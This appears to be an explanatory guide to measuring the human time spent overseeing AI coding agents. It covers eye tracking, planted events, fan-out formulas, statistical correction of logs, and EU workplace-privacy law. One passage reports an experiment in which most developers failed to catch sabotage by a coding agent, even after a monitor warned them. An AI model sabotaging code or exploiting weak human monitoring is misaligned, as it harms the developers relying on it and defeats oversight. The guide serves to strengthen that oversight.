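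Eye tracking can catch glances at an agent's window even when the person doesn't switch windows. It records fixations, the moments when the eyes rest on one spot. Researchers usually interpret these through what *EyeLayer* (2026) calls the eye-mind assumption, that a fixation lasts as long as the mental processing it supports. Estimating background monitoring doesn't require this assumption, only a record of how often the eyes went to the agent's window and how long they stayed. *GAZEAIDE* (2026) compares several suitable tools, including CodeGRITS, which combines gaze, editor events and screen recordings in JetBrains code editors. Tracking glances at an agent in a separate terminal would presumably need extra set-up.

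Eye tracking can both undercount and overcount the time people spend monitoring. It can miss monitoring because a person can notice a change at the edge of their vision without looking straight at it, and one of Long's interviewees relied on peripheral glances to follow three sessions. It can also count time when someone is looking at the agent's window but thinking about something else.

*Prompts at random moments* need careful wording. In the invented hour, "Were you looking at an agent just now?" would pick up the 2 minutes of glances, while "Were you keeping track of an agent?" might get a yes throughout the 30 minutes of report writing. Both questions are reasonable, but only the first estimates time spent looking at agents.

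Measuring short glances also takes many prompts. Two minutes in an hour is 3.3% of the time. By the work sampling formula, estimating that share to within one percentage point takes about 1,240 prompts, or about ten a day for 25 people over a working week. The number needed would be higher because answers from the same person resemble one another.

*Performance on a second task* is an indirect measure of attention, because people get less of the second task done when oversight takes more of their attention. Olsen and Goodrich suggested giving a robot's operator something else to do, such as mental arithmetic or reading email, and measuring how much of it they complete. They cite an experiment in which operators completed many more arithmetic problems when the robot they were driving was more autonomous.

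Ordinary work could serve as the second task. Suppose a developer writes 600 words of a report in an undisturbed half hour and 540 in a half hour with an agent running. She lost 10% of her output, or 3 minutes' worth. If her glances at the agent took 2 of those minutes, she presumably spent the third getting back into the report. Of the five methods, only this one captures the time spent getting back into the work. But writing speed varies so much that one comparison would mean very little. Olsen and Goodrich also use such scores to compare interfaces, not to calculate exact minutes.

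*Planted events* test whether people notice something that needs their attention. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) describes a simulation in which 12 people each supervised four drones in two half-hour sessions, one with 7 unexpected changes of plan and the other with 13. Operators who didn't realise at first that a drone needed attention took an average of 264 seconds to notice, compared with an average delay of 35 seconds when they were late only because they were busy with another drone.

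The 264 seconds may be too high, because Cummings and Mitchell took inactivity to mean that an operator hadn't noticed a problem. Someone working out a solution without touching the mouse would count as unaware.

The time someone takes to notice that an agent has stopped can give a rough estimate of monitoring time. Suppose an agent stops with a question at random moments, without a sound or notification, and a developer takes five minutes on average to notice. If she checks at regular intervals, she must check about every ten minutes, because on average the agent stops halfway between two checks. If she checks at random times, her checks must be about five minutes apart on average. At 15 seconds per check, she spends between 1.5 and 3 minutes an hour monitoring the agent. The estimate assumes that she notices the question whenever she looks.

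Researchers can plant subtler problems to test how well people check an agent's work. Dissanayake and colleagues planted both visible and silent failures, and the silent ones show whether people examine the work without being prompted. Long and colleagues cite an experiment with over 100 developers in which 94% failed to detect sabotage by a coding agent, and 56% accepted the malicious code even when a monitor had warned them. These tests are useful because attention declines during long watches, so someone who has the agent's window open all afternoon may still miss a problem.

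Whether participants know they are supposed to be checking affects what a study can measure. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), 12 employees of a large technology company had about five minutes per answer to judge whether agents' answers were right. This design shows how well people check when checking is their only task, but not whether they would interrupt other work to check.

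| Method | Cost | Intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| Window-focus records | Low; software can collect them for weeks | Shows which programs a person uses, unless it groups everything but the agent as "other" |
| Eye tracking | High; needs equipment and calibration for each person | The person wears glasses or works in front of a tracker |
| Random prompts | Low per prompt, but short glances take many | Interrupts work and may remind the person to check the agent |
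| Second task | Moderate; needs repeated sessions with and without an agent | Low if the task is ordinary work, high if it is mental arithmetic |
| Planted events | Moderate; someone has to design them and prevent real damage | People have to agree to some deception, and frequent events make them more watchful |

A team that wants a figure for ordinary working days would probably get the most useful estimate for the effort by combining window-focus records with a few harmless planted questions. The questions would partly make up for the glances missing from the records.

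### How many agents one person can run

Background monitoring has a surprisingly large effect on how many agents one person can supervise. Olsen and Goodrich call this number *fan-out* and calculate it as follows:

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time

Neglect time is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Suppose an agent needs 2 minutes of instruction and can then work alone for 10. During those 10 minutes its supervisor can instruct five other agents, so her fan-out, the number of agents she can supervise at once, is 12 / 2, or 6.

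Now suppose she also glances at each agent five times per cycle, for 15 seconds each. The cycle still lasts 12 minutes, because she glances while the agent is working. But each agent now takes 3.25 minutes of her attention instead of 2, so her fan-out falls to 12 / 3.25, or about 3.7. An employer who calculated fan-out from prompts and approvals alone would assign her six agents, which would need 19.5 minutes of attention in every 12-minute cycle.

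Olsen and Wood (2004) ran into this problem in *Fan-out*, in experiments with simulated robots. They first measured neglect time by sending robots out alone and timing how long they kept making progress. The results were consistently too high because real users watched the robots and redirected them before they got stuck. They switched to *activity time*, which is how long a robot keeps working after a command, whether or not anyone is watching. They divided this by an interaction time that includes monitoring. In the example above, this gives 10 / 3.25, or 3.1. The result is lower than 3.7 because it is the average number of agents running at any moment, which excludes agents receiving instructions.

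The number of glances depends partly on trust. *Human-Robot Interaction using VAHR* (2023) uses the term "indirect interaction time" for the attention a distrustful operator gives a robot after sending it off to work. A team that has just adopted an agent may therefore have a lower fan-out than it does six months later, even if the agent hasn't changed.

To measure fan-out, Olsen and Wood gave people 18 robots to search a maze, more than anyone could use, and counted how many were active on average. The average was 1.5 for robots that stopped at every obstacle and 5.1 for robots that could plan a way around nearby ones. With fewer obstacles, the average for the planning robots rose to 9.1. With the original obstacles but a lower-resolution display that forced people to scroll, it fell to 4.0. Participants competed for cash prizes, which the researchers had introduced because some earlier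 participants hadn't tried very hard, so fan-out in an office may well be lower.

Olsen and Wood also used the formula in reverse, dividing activity time by fan-out to estimate interaction time. Logs from coding agents contain both numbers needed for this estimate, but it is correct only if the agents take up all of the developer's attention. Suppose a developer's agents run for 10 minutes per command and she keeps four running on average. The formula gives 2.5 minutes of attention per command, including glances, which is the average time between her commands. If she spends half her time writing a report, the true figure is 1.25 minutes.

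A better display might also raise the number of coding agents one person can run at once. Long and colleagues had 16 developers work through sets of six small programming tasks, once with a dashboard that showed what each agent was doing and once without. The highest number of agents they ran at once averaged 2.3 without the dashboard and 3.3 with it. These figures are peaks, whereas Olsen and Wood's are averages, and some tasks depended on others, which limited how many agents were useful. The developers also didn't have to review the code, so the number they could have overseen properly is probably lower.

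The developers spent about three-quarters of the task time on monitoring in both conditions. This figure is far too high to use as an estimate of background monitoring because it seems to include everything after planning, including answering the agents' questions.

### When agents wait for people

The original formula assumes that the supervisor attends to each robot as soon as it needs her. Cummings and Mitchell added the time a vehicle waits because the operator is busy with another one or hasn't noticed the problem:

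fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + the vehicle's wait) + 1

This wait is the reverse of the waiting time defined in the first section, when the person waits for the system. Suppose each agent in the earlier example waits an average of 2 minutes per cycle for its supervisor. The five glances take 1.25 of the 10 minutes for which she could otherwise neglect the agent, leaving 8.75 minutes.

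| What the calculation includes | Calculation | Fan-out |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction only | 10 / 2 + 1 | 6 |
| Interaction and glances | 8.75 / 3.25 + 1 | 3.7 |
| Interaction, glances and the agent's wait | 8.75 / (3.25 + 2) + 1 | 2.7 |

In the drone simulation, including these waits lowered the predicted fan-out by 36% to 67%, depending on how much the software helped. The drop was 36% even in the most automated version, which armed and fired weapons by itself unless the operator objected within 30 seconds. Only three people used each version, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Operators' failure to notice problems caused 63% of all waiting in the easier sessions and 72% in the harder ones.

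The correction is probably too strict for most coding agents. A drone that flies into a threat area while it waits may be lost, so counting the wait as lost capacity makes sense. When a coding agent stops to ask a question, its wait takes none of the supervisor's time. She could still run three or four agents, but each would finish later. For staffing, the 3.7 figure is more useful if delays do little harm. The 2.7 figure is safer if an agent can do damage before anyone notices.

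Neither figure fully accounts for the time people need to reorient themselves when they switch between agents. Cummings and Mitchell tracked the cursor and could tell when an operator had turned to a particular drone, but not when the operator had understood its situation. They therefore couldn't separate reorientation time from the rest of the 82 seconds an operator took on average to deal with a drone.

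### Dividing shared minutes among agents

When a supervisor looks over a screen that shows several agents, it isn't obvious which of them the time belongs to. Suppose that in one hour she spends 6 minutes on agent A, 4 on agent B, 2 on agent C, and another 6 looking over all three at once. Her oversight time, without any waiting, is 18 minutes. There are three common ways to treat the shared 6 minutes:

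- *Count them once*, as a separate item that belongs to no agent.
- *Split them equally*, so that each agent gets 2 minutes. METR's published pipeline uses this rule when it merges parallel sessions in logs.
- *Charge them in full* to every agent, and subtract the 12 extra minutes when calculating the person's total.

| Rule | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C | Adjustment | Person's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
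| Count once | 6 | 4 | 2 | +6 | 18 |
| Split equally | 8 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 18 |
| Charge in full | 12 | 10 | 8 | −12 | 18 |

If her time costs $60 an hour, overseeing agent C costs $2, $4 or $8 depending on the rule, but the total is always $18, or 18 minutes. Mixing the rules or forgetting the adjustment can make the total wrong. Adding up the bottom row without the adjustment gives 30 minutes of oversight, and leaving the shared time out of the top row gives 12.

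Counting once is best for deciding whether to stop using an agent. Without agent C, she would save its 2 minutes but might spend just as long looking over the other two. Charging in full shows how long someone had each agent in view, which an investigator might want to know after an accident. Splitting equally suits a company that has to divide the whole 18 minutes among several clients' bills.

But an equal split can be unfair to some of those clients. Several developers interviewed by Long and colleagues picked one main task to follow closely and checked the others later, so the main task probably received most of the shared attention. The rule also makes each agent appear to need less supervision as the number of agents grows. If the supervisor starts three more and still spends 6 minutes looking over the screen, agent A's time falls from 8 minutes to 7, even though she spends as much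 time as before on agent A alone.

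## Combining the methods into one estimate

A team can estimate its oversight time by logging everyone, observing a few people, and using the observations to correct the logs. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) describes a way to combine many easily obtained measurements with a few trusted ones and still get valid confidence intervals. Treating the easily obtained measurements as correct would carry over any bias, while using only the trusted ones usually leaves a wide margin of error. The paper's easily obtained measurements are predictions from machine-learning systems, but minutes calculated from a log are similar, since they are also plentiful and possibly wrong.

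### The procedure

1. Fix the definition. Write down whose time counts and which components it includes, and give observers categories that match.
2. Log everyone over the same weeks, with one rule for gaps and each person's parallel sessions merged.
3. Observe a random sample of people and days. A computer should pick them, because managers tend to suggest their best people and volunteers may be unusually keen on agents.
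4. Ask everyone two or three short questions about oversight outside the hours and places that the log and the observers cover.
5. Correct the logged total, using the days measured both ways.
6. Report a range, along with the definition and the dates.

The team should settle the rule for gaps before it looks at the observers' results. Otherwise, it could choose the idle threshold that comes closest to those results and then use the same results to correct the estimate. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) warns that using the same data to build a measure and to correct it makes the confidence intervals too narrow. To tune the threshold, the team can use a few pilot days and leave them out of the correction.

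### An invented example

A company has 200 people who supervise agents. Its logs show an average of 5.0 hours of oversight a week per supervisor, or one hour a day, counting only working hours. Observers then follow 20 randomly chosen supervisors for one day each. On those 20 days the logs record 20 hours of oversight and the observers record 30, so the ratio of observed to logged hours is 30 / 20, or 1.5. The corrected average is 5.0 × 1.5, or 7.5 hours a week.

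A different sample of 20 days would have given a slightly different ratio. To estimate this variation, the team subtracts 1.5 times the logged time from the observed time for each day. If those differences have a standard deviation of 0.45 hours, the standard error of the ratio is 0.45 / (√20 × 1.0), or about 0.1. The 95% interval for the ratio is then roughly 1.3 to 1.7, which gives 6.5 to 8.5 hours a week.

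That range covers only random sampling error. If people spend 10% more time on oversight because someone is watching them, the true figure is about 6.8 hours (7.5 / 1.1), and observing more days won't reveal the error.

The team could also add the missing time instead of multiplying. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives a general formula, which for this purpose becomes:

estimate = λ × (average logged time of unobserved people) + average of (observed time − λ × logged time) among observed people

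λ sets how much the estimate relies on the logs. When λ is 0, the estimate doesn't use them, and when λ is 1, it is the logged average plus the observed shortfall. In the example, a λ of 1 gives 1.0 + (1.5 − 1.0) = 1.5 hours a day, or 7.5 a week again. The estimate is unbiased for any λ fixed in advance, even if the logs are biased.

Multiplying and adding give different answers if the observed days were unusually busy. If the logs had shown 24 hours on those days and the observers had recorded 36, the ratio would still be 1.5 and the estimate 7.5 hours. Adding the shortfall of 0.6 hours a day would give 8.0 hours. Multiplying assumes that the missing time grows with the logged time, while adding assumes that it is the same every day. A plot of observed against logged time should show which assumption is more accurate.

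Some logs need no correction. *proxymate* (2026), a paper on when to adjust an easily collected measure, proves that correcting a measure that is already adequate increases the average squared error. A ratio of 1.02 is a good reason to leave the logs alone if its interval runs from 0.97 to 1.07. If the interval runs from 0.6 to 1.4, the team has observed too few days to tell whether the logs need correcting.

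### Explaining a higher survey figure

Now suppose the company also surveys all 200 supervisors, and their answers average 9 hours a week. The team should first check whether the survey and the observers used the same definition of oversight, since counting waiting time in only one of them could produce the whole 1.5-hour gap. In this example, both used the same definition.

Only the survey covers evenings. Respondents separately reported 8 hours a week of oversight during working hours and 1 hour a week in the evenings. The observers had gone home by then, and the company left evening activity out of its logged total, so evening work explains one hour of the gap.

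To explain the other half hour, the team asks the 20 observed people the same question the morning after their observed day. They report a total of 32 hours, while the observers recorded 30. At that rate, people who spend 7.5 hours would report 8.0, which accounts for the remaining half hour. The extra time may be exaggeration, or time spent thinking about an agent's work that looked to the observers like something else. If the observed people had reported exactly 30 hours, the team would need another explanation, perhaps that the busiest supervisors were more likely to answer the survey.

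A survey and usage logs can agree on total time even when people misremember the details. In *Reported vs. Logged ChatGPT Use*, Voncken (2025) compared a survey with donated ChatGPT histories and found similar minutes per session. But the share of people whose typical prompt was a paragraph was 54 percentage points higher in the survey than in the histories, which contained many more one-line prompts. Each group had only 24 people, but it is still worth mentioning short exchanges explicitly in a question about oversight time.

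Adding survey answers to a corrected figure can easily count the same work twice. If the survey had asked about checking done "outside the agent's program" and people had answered 2.5 hours a week, adding that to the corrected 7.5 would give 10 hours. But 1.5 of the 2.5 hours were code review in a browser during the working day, which the observers saw and the ratio already includes. Only the evening hour is new, so the total is 8.5 hours. The logged total also has to exclude evening activity, or the ratio will scale it up before the survey adds it again.

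The estimate of one evening hour is based only on memory, so it needs its own margin of error. If it could be off by half an hour either way, and that error is unrelated to the error in the ratio, the combined margin is √(1.0² + 0.5²), or about 1.1 hours. The company could then report 8.5 hours a week, with a range of 7.4 to 9.6, and state that one of those hours is self-reported.

### When one ratio fails

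An average ratio can hide large differences between groups. The 20 observed days might break down like this:

| Supervisors | Logged hours | Observed hours | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 10 | 12 | 1.2 |
| Experts | 10 | 18 | 1.8 |
| All | 20 | 30 | 1.5 |

Experts might have a higher ratio of actual to logged hours than novices because they read more code in other programs. The overall ratio is accurate as long as each group contributes half of the logged hours. If experts contribute 80% of the logged hours a year later and the logged average is still 5.0, the true figure is 8.4 hours, but the old ratio still gives 7.5. The overall ratio is also wrong for individuals. For a novice who logs 5 hours, it gives 7.5, when 6 is more likely.

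Ten-minute windows can overstate oversight time for people who run many agents, so the correction can move their estimates in the wrong direction. If the log shows 10 hours of oversight and observers find 8, the ratio of observed to logged time is 0.8, but multiplying by 1.5 would raise the estimate from 10 hours to 15.

Statisticians call an error *differential* when it depends on the groups or conditions a study compares. *Measurement error in continuous endpoints in randomised trials* shows that such errors can change how often a trial finds an effect that doesn't exist. For example, a new dashboard that lets people read changes inside the agent's program would make logged time rise even if nobody read for longer, so a team comparing people with and without it needs a ratio for each group.

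A product update can cause the same problem for a whole company. Suppose an update moves some approvals to a phone app that the log doesn't cover, and logged time falls from 5.0 hours to 4.0. People still spend 7.5 hours, so the correct ratio of actual to logged time rises from 1.5 to about 1.9. If the company kept using 1.5, it would report 6.0 hours and might wrongly conclude that it had cut oversight time by 20%.

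### How many days, and how often

In the simulations in *Measurement error in continuous endpoints in randomised trials*, corrections worked with a calibration sample of at least 15 people. Fifteen is better treated as a minimum than a target, because *Does Timing Matter?* warns that estimates of measurement error are highly skewed in small samples, so the true range may extend further on one side than the other. A bootstrap, which redraws the 20 people at random thousands of times and recalculates the ratio each time, can show whether it does.

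Logs reduce the number of days that observers need to cover. If daily oversight time varies between people with a standard deviation of one hour, observing 20 days without logs would give a margin of error of about 2.2 hours a week. Reducing that to 1.0 hour would take about 96 days, compared with 20 when the team also uses logs. But the logs of 200 people don't count as 200 observations. According to *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), treating easily collected measurements as trusted ones leads researchers to underestimate how many trusted ones they need. The paper's formulas account for both kinds.

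How the team chooses the days also matters. *Systematic review of statistical approaches to quantify, or correct for, measurement error*, which covers studies of diet, concludes that a calibration study should be large enough and representative of the main study. Observing one office in a quiet week would not meet that standard. But elaborate sampling may not be worth the effort. *Sampling Strategies for Internal Validation Samples for Exposure Measurement–Error Correction* compared ways to choose people for a study that used waist measurements in place of body scans, and found little benefit from deliberately including more people with extreme values. A simple random sample should be enough for an overall figure, though a team that wants separate ratios for novices and experts needs enough of each.

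None of these papers sets a timetable for repeating the check, and the right interval depends on how quickly habits and software change. The team should repeat it after any update that changes where people read or approve work, and when people start running noticeably more agents at once. Otherwise, twice a year seems reasonable while agents are changing this fast. Relying on routine checks alone is risky because a new sample of 20 days would detect a rise in the ratio from 1.5 to 1.9, as in the phone example, only about two times in three.

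### Choosing among the methods

Some teams can't afford the whole procedure, and some questions don't need it.

| Method | Records | Misses | Usual error | Cost | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction logs | Times of prompts and approvals | Silent reading, other programs, glances | Too low, but often too high for people with many agents | Low | Trends across everyone |
| Observer in the room | Everything visible | Evenings, thoughts | Probably too high, if people check more when watched | High | Correcting the logs |
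| Screen recordings | Everything on the screen | Phones, paper, where the eyes are | Monitoring too high, reading too low | High, because labelling is slow | Splitting time into components |
| Diary for yesterday | Work anywhere | Short episodes | Varies with the wording | Low | Work outside the log |
| Random prompts | The present moment | Moments when people are too busy to answer | Too low if oversight keeps them busy | Moderate | Background monitoring |

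A manager can tell from logs alone whether oversight time is rising, as long as the software and the way people use it stay the same. But they need the corrected figure to plan staffing.

### Privacy and the law in the EU

A log detailed enough to measure attention can also reveal private details, such as when someone went to the toilet. Opinion 2/2017 from the Article 29 Working Party, which then brought together the EU's data protection regulators, explains how data protection law applies to monitoring at work. The opinion is guidance rather than law, and it takes the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) into account, though it was published before the GDPR took effect in 2018.

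According to the opinion, employers can rarely rely on consent, because employees are seldom free to refuse. An employer will usually have to show a legitimate interest and choose the least intrusive method that serves it, and employees keep the right to object. The Working Party thought that logging remote workers' keystrokes and mouse movements or capturing their screens was disproportionate, and that employers were very unlikely to have a legal basis for it. It suggested sampling as an alternative to continuous monitoring, which is a reason to record a small validation sample rather than everyone all year.

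Logging everyone is harder to justify, even when the logs already exist. One of the opinion's examples of illegitimate reuse is an employer installing a system to protect property and then using it to monitor employees' performance. A company that keeps agent logs for billing or security should therefore assess the new purpose separately and tell staff about it before calculating anyone's hours. The Working Party also recommended involving a representative sample of employees and reviewing the monitoring policy at least once a year.

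A French case shows where the limits may lie. In December 2024 the French regulator, CNIL, fined a real estate company €40,000 for excessive surveillance, which included continuous filming with sound. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2025), the company also used software with an idle threshold, which registered inactivity when an employee didn't touch the keyboard or mouse for 3 to 15 minutes. Another law firm, Arthur Cox, notes that the software tracked working time and evaluated the productivity of remote workers.

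Amazon fared better in court. Its French warehouse staff carry scanners, and the EDPB's *Employee monitoring* describes how the company used the scans to calculate each person's productivity and periods of inactivity. CNIL fined Amazon €32 million. ACA-Europe's *Flash 1 2026* (2026) reports that on December 23, 2025, France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, found the inactivity indicators lawful but ruled that Amazon had broken the law by keeping them all for 31 days for a variety of purposes. The court cut the fine to €15 million. The ruling may not apply to office work, but it suggests that how long a company keeps the data can matter as much as what it measures.

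The rules may soon change. Aloisi and De Stefano (2026), in *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*, argue that existing EU laws don't cover every software tool that employers use to manage staff. The European Commission's Executive Vice-President Roxana Mînzatu hoped the Commission would adopt its proposal for a Quality Jobs Act, with a chapter on such tools, in early December 2026. According to a European Trade Union Institute study described by Turki (2026) in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, the Commission's planned changes to the GDPR would reduce workers' data rights.

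A team can measure oversight time without keeping much personal data. It needs the times of events but not the text of prompts, and it can delete the times once it has weekly totals. For the correction, it needs two numbers for each observed day, which it can label with a random code instead of a name. People should be able to pause the recording while they are being observed. Some people picked for observation will decline, and the team can compare their logged totals with those of the people who agree. If those who decline log twice as many hours, the ratio may not apply to them.

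### When time becomes a target

People who know their employer counts their minutes have a reason to manipulate the count. The Working Party warned that monitoring pressures employees to conform so they don't look unusual. No published study seems to have measured how people manipulate oversight time, but the logs are easy to game. Under the ten-minute-window rule, someone could have a whole lunch hour counted as oversight by typing "ok" once every ten minutes. They could also inflate a measure based on window focus by keeping the agent's window in front all day.

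Correcting the logs with an outdated ratio makes this worse. Suppose staff spend 7.5 hours on oversight and the logs record 5.0, a ratio of 1.5. If staff start clicking more and the logs record 7.0 hours, the old ratio gives an estimate of 10.5 hours, even though staff still spend 7.5. A new validation sample would reveal the problem, because the ratio would fall to about 1.1.

A target for reducing oversight time may be dangerous, because people can meet it most quickly by approving work without reading it. Aloisi and De Stefano point out that a system can comply with data protection rules and still impose unreasonable targets. It is safer to use the time figures for planning, publish them only for groups large enough that individuals can't be identified, and judge the quality of oversight separately, for example by planting faults and checking whether reviewers catch them.

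### A checklist for someone else's figure

A figure is unusable if its author can't say whose time it measures and what that time includes. Poor answers to the other questions are reasons to widen the range.

- Is it human time, or the time a program was running?
- Does it include waiting, background monitoring, and checks in other programs?
- What is it divided by: tasks, working days, people who use AI, or all employees?
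- How did the author fill the gaps between events, and does the total change much under another rule?
- If people ran several agents at once, did the author count shared minutes once?
- Did anyone measure the same people on the same days in a second way?
- Who is missing? Look for people who declined to take part, and for colleagues who check AI output they didn't ask for.
- Does the calculation depend on a guess about how long the work would have taken without AI?
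- Which version of the product did people use, and has it changed since?
- Does the range cover anything besides sampling error?
- Did the people measured, or whoever published the figure, stand to gain from a high or low number?
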